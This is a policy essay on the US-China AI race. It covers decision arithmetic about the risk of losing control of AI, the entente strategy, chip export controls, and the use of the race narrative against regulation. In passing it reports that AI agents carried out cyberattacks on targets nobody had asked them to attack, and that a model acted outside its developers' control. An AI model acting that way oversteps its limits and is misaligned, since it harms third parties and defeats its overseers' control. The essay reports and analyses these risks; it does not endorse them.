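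A hypothetical example can show how much depends on whose interests count and how much on whether agreement is possible. Suppose a leading democracy is racing one other country and has an 80% chance of winning if people keep control of AI. Let *r* be the chance that the race ends in loss of control, an outcome that counts as −1 for everyone. The alternative is an agreement that leaves the two countries equal and carries no such risk.

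In terms of the leader's national interest, victory is worth 1, agreed parity 0.7 and defeat 0. The expected value of racing is then 0.8 × (1 − *r*) − *r*, or 0.8 − 1.8*r*. Racing is therefore better than agreed parity only if *r* is below about 5.6%.

Suppose that, for humanity, a democratic victory is worth 0.9, the rival's victory 0.1 and parity 0.7. If people keep control, a race is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, on average. Allowing for loss of control changes this to 0.74 − 1.74*r*, which is more than 0.7 only if *r* is below about 2.3%. Someone who thinks any single winner would abuse its power might value either victory at 0.5. A race would then be worth at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 for parity.

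Suppose that no agreement is possible and the rival will race regardless. If the leader holds back, the rival has a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI and otherwise wins. The leader has to compare this outcome with a race between the two countries.

| Whose interests count | Highest *r* at which racing beats parity | Highest *r* at which racing beats letting the rival race alone |
|---|---|---|
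| **The leading nation** | 5.6% | 50% |
| **Humanity, if a democratic victory is much better** | 2.3% | 43% |
| **Humanity, if either victory is equally bad** | Never | 10% |

Replacing the nation's interests with humanity's lowers the limit from 5.6% to 2.3%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of the risk. If no agreement is possible, the limit rises to 50% for the nation and 43% for humanity. The chance of an agreement therefore matters far more than the choice between national and human interests for someone who believes that a democratic victory would be much better for the world. The choice between interests matters more for someone who thinks the two sides' victories would be equally bad, because that person would join the race only if doing so made loss of control less likely than letting the rival race alone.

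An imperfect agreement falls in between. If the rival has a one-in-five chance of cheating and winning without losing control of its AI, the limit is about 13% for the nation and 9% for humanity, again assuming a democratic victory is much better. The results also depend on how bad loss of control would be. If it counted as −10 for humanity because it would prevent all later generations from living, racing would beat a reliable agreement only if the risk were below about 0.4%.

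The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, which favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts to race gives its rival evidence that agreement is impossible and that holding back would mean defeat. A government could then be right that its rival was racing but overlook how its own actions had contributed to the rival's decision.

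## A coalition of democracies and the chip export controls

Aschenbrenner's case rested mainly on American power. Other writers speak for the democracies as a group and argue that everyone would benefit if this group led in AI. The policy closest to this idea is the set of American rules that has limited China's access to advanced AI chips, and to the machines that make them, since October 2022. The rules match the idea only loosely, because one government writes them, its officials disagree about their purpose, and some of the restricted countries are democracies.

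### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei hoped that AI would cure diseases and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. Better propaganda and surveillance would help dictators in particular. Amodei therefore proposed an *entente strategy*, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would protect its own supply of chips, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines.

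The lead would give the coalition military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, a share in the benefits of AI to offer any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

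He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. India, however, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A coalition that shared powerful AI would also have to stop its partners from using it in ways they had promised not to.

The 2024 essay did not specify which countries would belong to the coalition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) proposed starting with democracies that share the same values and later admitting other countries that met its standards. Members would share chips freely, coordinate safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and refuse to use AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. He wrote that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join."

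Amodei thought this would serve humanity mainly because, as Aschenbrenner had also argued, AI could make dictatorship permanent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he said he thought the Chinese people were the most likely victims. He also opposed parity between the two sides. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*, he expected two equal AI powers to be less stable than two nuclear ones, because each might believe it could win a war. The Palme Commission had recommended parity.

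Amodei ranked democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might use AI to seize power, and wanted to prohibit them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, still found his view of the world "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. It pointed out that the strongest member of his coalition had recently invaded another country. The objection matters because countries outside the coalition would have no vote on how it used its military superiority, and could join later only on terms set by the first members.

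### Sam Altman's democratic AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a similar argument in The Washington Post in July 2024. He described a choice between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". He called for better protection against theft, many more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

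Altman gave more weight than Amodei to building AI infrastructure and less to keeping chips from China. In his version, friendly countries would gain from the American industry's expansion, and democratic values would spread with its products. He wrote little about the danger that nobody could control the technology. Both men lead companies that could profit from their proposals, though by E. H. Carr's reasoning they could still be entirely sincere. Public support for data centres lowers the companies' costs, and chip restrictions slow their Chinese competitors.

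The phrase "no third option" also leaves out an agreement between the two sides, which might limit AI without settling which political system is better. The INF Treaty limited missiles in this way.

### Tegmark's objection and the risk of permanent dictatorship

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, criticized the entente strategy on different grounds in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that "scaling quickly" meant racing to build AGI. If the West raced, China would almost certainly race too, and both would neglect safety. He argued that because researchers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, whoever built it first would lose control of it, and the losers of the race would suffer the same fate as the winner. He called this a "suicide race", unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

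On this view, it makes no difference how many countries join the coalition or how well it treats them, because a democratic government is no better able than a dictatorship to control a machine that nobody understands.

Tegmark's alternative was *tool AI*, systems that people can control and that do specific jobs, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each government would, out of self-interest, set safety standards for AI as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to quantify the risk of failure and show that it was very low, as makers of jet engines do. After adopting standards separately, the United States and China would have reason to harmonise them and to press other countries to follow. Tegmark wrote of the two "jointly strong-arming" the rest of the world, so smaller states would have little more say in his plan than in Amodei's.

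The usual reply is that authoritarian dominance could also last forever. One reader of Tegmark's post suggested this was the real disagreement. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25% and guessed that Amodei saw a 50 to 75% chance of permanent authoritarian rule if nobody acted to prevent it. People who agree with Tegmark tend to think loss of control is much more likely and permanent dictatorship much less likely.

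A simple calculation shows how much these guesses matter. Suppose that racing brings a 25% risk of extinction and no risk of dictatorship, while holding back brings a 50% risk of permanent dictatorship and no risk of extinction. Racing is better only if dictatorship is more than half as bad as extinction. If the risks are instead 5% and 75%, racing is better if dictatorship is more than a fifteenth as bad. The real choice is more complicated, because a race could also end in a dictatorship, and a country that raced alone could still lose control of its AI.

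Amodei replied again in January 2026 that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Tegmark answers that no dictator wants to lose power to a machine either. That is a good reason for China not to build an AI that its leaders know they cannot control, but they might be more optimistic than Tegmark about controlling it. Another of his readers argued that the winning move is agreement, which is different from simply not playing.

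### Amodei's change of position in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The only realistic way he saw to gain some time was to slow China down by denying it chips, then spend part of the resulting lead on building AI more carefully. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable.

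His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. Earlier calls for a slowdown had made little sense to him because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

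The plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same access as employees, the companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". According to Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

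Amodei kept the rest of the entente strategy. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in his September essay he warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and asked for continued limits on chip sales, but also said that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what that cooperation would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

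Amodei wanted to gain an extra year or two for safety research. Four months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had put the American lead over China at "at least several months", so a slowdown by the democracies alone could use up the whole lead before gaining that time. This makes cooperation with China hard to avoid. The company argued that stricter chip controls could stretch the lead to between 12 and 24 months, and that China would be more willing to discuss safety with a country far ahead of it. The nuclear cases give mixed support to the second claim. The Soviet Union accepted the INF Treaty after NATO had deployed missiles it could trade away, but an American monopoly on the bomb had not persuaded Stalin to accept international control.

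### From the first chip controls to the H200

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. This gives the United States and its allies an unusual power to decide who can build the largest AI systems.

The Biden administration first used this power against China in October 2022. Each later rule either tried to close a loophole in the previous one or reversed it.

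| Date | Decision in Washington | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Exporters need a licence to send China chips that combine fast processing with fast connections, or advanced chipmaking machines | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections |
| **October 2023** | The limit applies to processing performance, whatever the speed of the connections | Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
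| **January 2025** | The "AI Diffusion Rule" extends licensing to most of the world | The Trump administration drops it in May without ever enforcing it |
| **April–August 2025** | The Trump administration blocks the H20, then allows sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese regulators discourage companies from buying it |
| **December 2025–January 2026** | The administration agrees to consider sales of the H200 case by case | American officials approve hundreds of thousands of chips |
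| **November 2026** | Suppliers need a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power through data centres abroad | Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers |

The sharpest reversal was the decision on the H200, whose processing performance is more than six times that of the H20. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Approved sales may not have taken place. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that they had stopped.

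### Two readings of the American interest

Amodei and Nvidia both appealed to American interests in the dispute over the H200. Amodei wanted to deny China the chips. In January he called the sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is 'crazy'* reported. Nvidia replied that a ban would lead China to develop its own alternatives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued for sales more bluntly in July 2025, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

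The two readings rest on different expectations about how quickly AI will develop. Amodei thinks the decisive period will be the next few years, when China cannot yet make enough good chips. If he is right, selling chips to China now would help it at the worst moment, and it would hardly matter whose chips Chinese companies bought in 2035. Someone who expects AI to develop over decades, more like electricity than the atomic bomb, has more reason to keep foreign customers and the influence that comes with them.

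They also disagree about the effects of dependence on American chips. Customers who rely on these chips are vulnerable to a later ban, which gives Washington leverage. But expecting a ban gives them a strong reason to find another supplier first, and every Chinese company has had reason to expect one since 2022. Selling older chips might delay the search for alternatives but is unlikely to end it.

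The two camps disagree much less about countries other than China. Anthropic, which opposes chip sales to China, also wants the US government to promote American AI abroad so that Chinese suppliers cannot establish themselves there.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import into China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing power, because this was a service and the provider sent the customer no goods. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China rented capacity this way, including in Southeast Asia.

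The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company on this scale.

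The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule came days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) connects the resignation to scrutiny of Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

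When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule and written its text. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement between departments. The resulting policy combines both readings of the national interest. Renting more than about 750 H100s to a Chinese company abroad now requires a licence, yet the same administration had approved the sale of more than a thousand times as many chips of similar power to Chinese-linked companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the combination, saying that the right chip restrictions were in place.

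### What the controls have done

The first well-known test of the controls came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American ones at a lower cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers had learned to do more with fewer chips, and that American companies were losing sales.

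Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, drew the opposite conclusion. The cost of training a model of any given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model was roughly in line with the trend. Companies would spend the savings on building more capable models, so they would want more chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, some of which Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and smugglers would find it much harder to move millions than tens of thousands. If China could not get that many chips, the United States and its allies might have the most powerful AI to themselves for a while, and might turn that into a lasting advantage.

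Chinese companies have mostly agreed that the shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who thought that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Companies that hope to buy such chips have a reason to stress their need for them, but these statements also embarrass a government that prefers to emphasise self-reliance.

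The gap between American and Chinese models is small. Anthropic estimates that American models lead by at least several months, but it has a strong interest in the controls and calls such estimates uncertain. KPBS reports that Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable. The size of the gap also depends on the measure, since a model can match its rivals on a test and still do worse at long, unfamiliar tasks.

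Anthropic attributes the small gap to evasion. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which was legal before November 2026. Chinese companies have also trained their models on answers from American models, a method called *distillation*. In September 2026 three American security agencies described this as "aggressive, malicious", while China's Commerce Ministry said that many AI companies use the method.

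This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because supporters of the controls can count a large gap as success and a small one as proof of loopholes. The remote-access rule offers a better test. If limited computing power holds Chinese companies back, the gap should widen once they can no longer rent chips abroad. If it does not, Brookings' emphasis on efficiency will look stronger, unless smuggling and distillation have replaced renting.

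China has made less progress in replacing the chips themselves. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China still lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei's production would still grow over that year if Nvidia's more than doubled. Staying ahead of China depends on relative computing power, but building a dangerous AI system requires only a certain absolute amount. The controls can delay China in reaching that amount without preventing it.

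### A partial security dilemma

Some of the dispute over chip controls fits the security dilemma well. American officials say they are protecting the country from Chinese military AI. Chinese leaders see that a rival can cut off the chips their economy depends on, so they invest in domestic industry and look for leverage of their own. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which foreign makers of cars, magnets and weapons need. Lee observes that both countries want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

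American and Chinese fears are also similar. Anthropic warned that China could have used a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits flaws in software, to penetrate American infrastructure if a Chinese company had built it first. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that American models with the same abilities threatened Chinese infrastructure.

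The theory fits less well with China's drive for self-sufficiency, which began before the controls. The Made in China 2025 programme started in 2015, and the state was already investing heavily in chips when the United States first imposed a ban of this kind. The controls probably changed the behaviour of private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products and now had a reason to help Chinese suppliers improve.

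The entente strategy also has goals beyond safety. Amodei wanted the coalition to isolate its worst adversaries, and suggested in January 2026 that democracies use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who concluded that the strategy threatened the Communist Party's rule would be reading it correctly. Amodei in turn points to the party's record of surveillance and repression. The conflict over which political system should survive is real, and better communication would not remove it. The two sides share an interest in avoiding loss of control of AI, but each side's fear that the other will pull ahead can keep both from acting on it.

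### Allies and countries outside the coalition

The chip rules have generally depended on the risk of diversion to China and each country's closeness to Washington, rather than favouring democracies as the entente strategy would. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, almost unlimited access to chips. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members, leaving out Poland among others, and the European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's members. India, Israel and Brazil were also left out.

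The November 2026 rule formally ended that system but created new distinctions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two of the world's largest democracies, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exception, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so an American company may find it easier than a Brazilian one to equip a data centre in Brazil. Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, can still receive chips without a licence if Washington has pre-approved every company involved.

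Governments in these countries have a reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia gains from hosting data centres for both American and Chinese customers, and stricter rules put part of that business at risk, though Malaysia has no say in them.

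Close allies have reasons for concern too. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 after American pressure, at some cost to companies that sold to China. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off access to AI models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models on 12 June, one day after Amodei's essay proposing that the coalition share AI's benefits. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the private letter to the company restricted use from other countries and by foreign citizens inside the United States. The order apparently followed a warning that users could get around one model's safeguards. The government may have had a good reason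 to act, but allied governments learned that their citizens could lose access within a day to a service they relied on.

From outside the coalition, its appeal to safety can look like a commercial strategy. Fudan University sees Anthropic's proposals as part of an effort to build "an AI safety narrative that reinforces its market position". American officials could say the same about Chinese companies that offer cheap models to developing countries. Anthropic worries that Huawei and Alibaba could win many of those customers with less advanced but good enough products. Poor countries benefit from this competition as long as they can buy from both sides, because they can bargain with each over prices and conditions. They would lose much of that freedom if either side won completely.

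## The race with China as an argument against AI regulation

The United States uses chip controls to slow China's AI development. American companies and officials also cite the rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate AI at home. They argue that rules would delay American developers but not Chinese ones, that China would then take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than anything the rules could prevent. The argument depends on the *race narrative*, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win.

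Securitization, or treating an issue as a security threat, usually gives a government extra powers. Here, lawmakers who accept that the nation is in danger respond by not using their power to regulate. The extraordinary measure is to spare the AI industry the kind of safety rules that already apply to makers of aircraft and medicines.

### From Zuckerberg's testimony to SB 1047

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the rivalry as an argument about regulation in April 2018, when he testified before the Senate about how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive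 threat". He accepted that facial recognition needed users' special consent, but warned that if the United States restricted innovation in such areas, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules.

Others soon used the argument in other policy debates. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, finds it in disputes over antitrust law, data privacy and state support for AI development.

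The argument reached a wide audience in 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable disasters, take precautions, and be able to shut them down. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance.

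The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but gave a different reason, objecting that the bill singled out models by size and cost and so ignored smaller systems that people might use in dangerous settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Opponents of SB 1047 had also predicted harm to start-ups, freely available software and California's economy. A governor has reason to care about these harms, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked.

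### OpenAI's submission and the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI's reply of 13 March warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, which cited the country in support of every proposal. OpenAI wanted the government to speed up data centre construction, use more AI itself, protect companies from various state laws, and let them train models on copyrighted material.

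Some of these requests have more to do with China than others. A shortage of electricity directly limits how many large models American companies can train. Copyright law mainly determines whether AI companies have to pay authors and publishers. It would affect the race only if paying them or losing access to their work noticeably slowed American developers, and a government worried about that could cover the cost itself.

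OpenAI had not always opposed strict rules. In May 2023 its head, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, recounts that Altman had already warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and told them OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

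The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for data centres, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. These proposals resemble OpenAI's, but OpenAI may not have persuaded anyone, since several of the officials responsible came from technology investment and already held similar views. The plan also supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, so the administration did not think that every safety measure helped China.

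Trump's advisers used the race narrative to justify selling more American technology abroad. A few months earlier, Biden's officials had used it to justify nearly the opposite policy, the chip controls. The narrative does not determine a policy by itself, because officials who accept it still have to decide what winning means.

The Action Plan's opening line had an effect in China too. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the plan appeared. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a security dilemma could spread from weapons to regulation, with each country's reluctance to regulate weakening supporters of regulation in the other.

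### Overriding state laws

Congress has passed little AI regulation, so AI companies' main concern has been state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters said that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Many Republicans who wanted to beat China also wanted their states to be able to protect children, consumers and musicians.

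The effort continued after this defeat. On 19 November 2025, Trump said that separate state rules could help China overtake the United States and called for one federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US in AI* (2025). The next month he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its head, Doug Kelly, said a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain the lead.

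The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable even without China. A company that must follow 50 different sets of rules spends money on lawyers without making anyone safer. But this is an argument for uniform rules, which could be strict. The 2025 ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal safety law. Dario Amodei separates the two issues most clearly. He proposed principles for federal AI legislation in November 2026, and the blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented them as a minimum and opposed a broad override of state laws.

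### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

Trump's position shifted several times in 2026. On 21 May he called off an executive order on AI hours before the planned signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way (Fortune, 2026). By June he had signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI model had recently acted outside its developers' control, and Semafor reported that Trump was considering further restrictions.

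Trump took the opposite position after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Asked about it the next day, he said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI, wins", and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Kelly had made a similar argument in the spring, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Cold War governments had used the same technique of linking domestic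 opponents to a foreign rival.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that losing would threaten every American. But he also wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with the heads of the AI companies. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for immediate action to slow AI development. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) points out that neither said what Congress should do.

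David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting protection from lawsuits over cyberattacks carried out with their products. His advice does not fit well with the warning about China, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the American lead as much as one required by law. It also overlooks Amodei's reason for wanting coordination. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, and the technology advances at nearly the same speed.

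On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so his remark at the ceremony that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" referred to AI in general. He added that there would probably be no second place. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Within days Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The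 Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The administration had therefore accepted that the companies could undergo audits and maintain safety teams without losing to China. If they can take these steps voluntarily, a law requiring them would add little delay beyond paperwork and legal risk, and it would also cover companies that did not sign the accord. The race is a stronger argument against limits on how fast AI may improve, but the accord contains no such limits.

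### How researchers have studied the race narrative

*Mainframes* (Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured how common the race narrative was in the press. It analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI published over seven years. The number of articles that presented AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles fell because coverage of other aspects of AI grew faster. The narrative therefore seemed widespread partly because AI coverage as a whole had grown. The study predates ChatGPT and covers only published articles, so it cannot show what lobbyists were telling officials at the time or have told them since.

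*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and its development by American companies serves American values. She calls the last idea "AI nationalism". For example, William Dally of Nvidia wanted to balance concerns about national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies.

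Leach discusses representative examples, so her method shows which ideas were present but not how common they were. The paper also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. The narrative did not always lead to opposition to rules. Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach, but said in the same statement that "something needs to be done". The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought a pause in AI development would not happen, yet in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models.

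*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, traces the narrative of a race with China from companies to policy. Transformer's article, which one of the paper's authors wrote, draws much of its evidence from the paper. The paper examines newspaper advertisements, company submissions, testimony and political donations, and considers what each speaker wanted from the government. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had earlier told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI was competing for military contracts at the time and won one worth $249 million.

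This evidence shows that many people who warned of a Chinese victory could profit from being believed. It is weaker evidence that their warnings influenced policy, because a search for uses of the race narrative will find them without showing how often companies relied on other arguments, or whether officials would have decided differently without it. The study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells is a useful check, since it found hardly any overlap between talk of regulation and talk of an adversary. Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses. Its main funder, the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which the article counts among the groups that shaped Biden's policy towards China.

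Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. AI companies do have privileged information, since only they know what their unreleased models can do, and few members of Congress can judge for themselves how far behind a Chinese competitor is. But the same companies are the main source of warnings about loss of control, so a sceptic who dismisses everything they say about China would have to explain why their safety warnings deserve more trust.

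### What rules would cost

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law in China, asks whether giving up regulation would make a country safer even if the race is real. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow innovation significantly, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would.

Abiri challenges the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He argues that if rivals catch up this quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. A defender of the race argument can reply that delay is most dangerous for a country with a small lead. As in the dispute over chip sales, which side is right depends on whether the next few years will be decisive.

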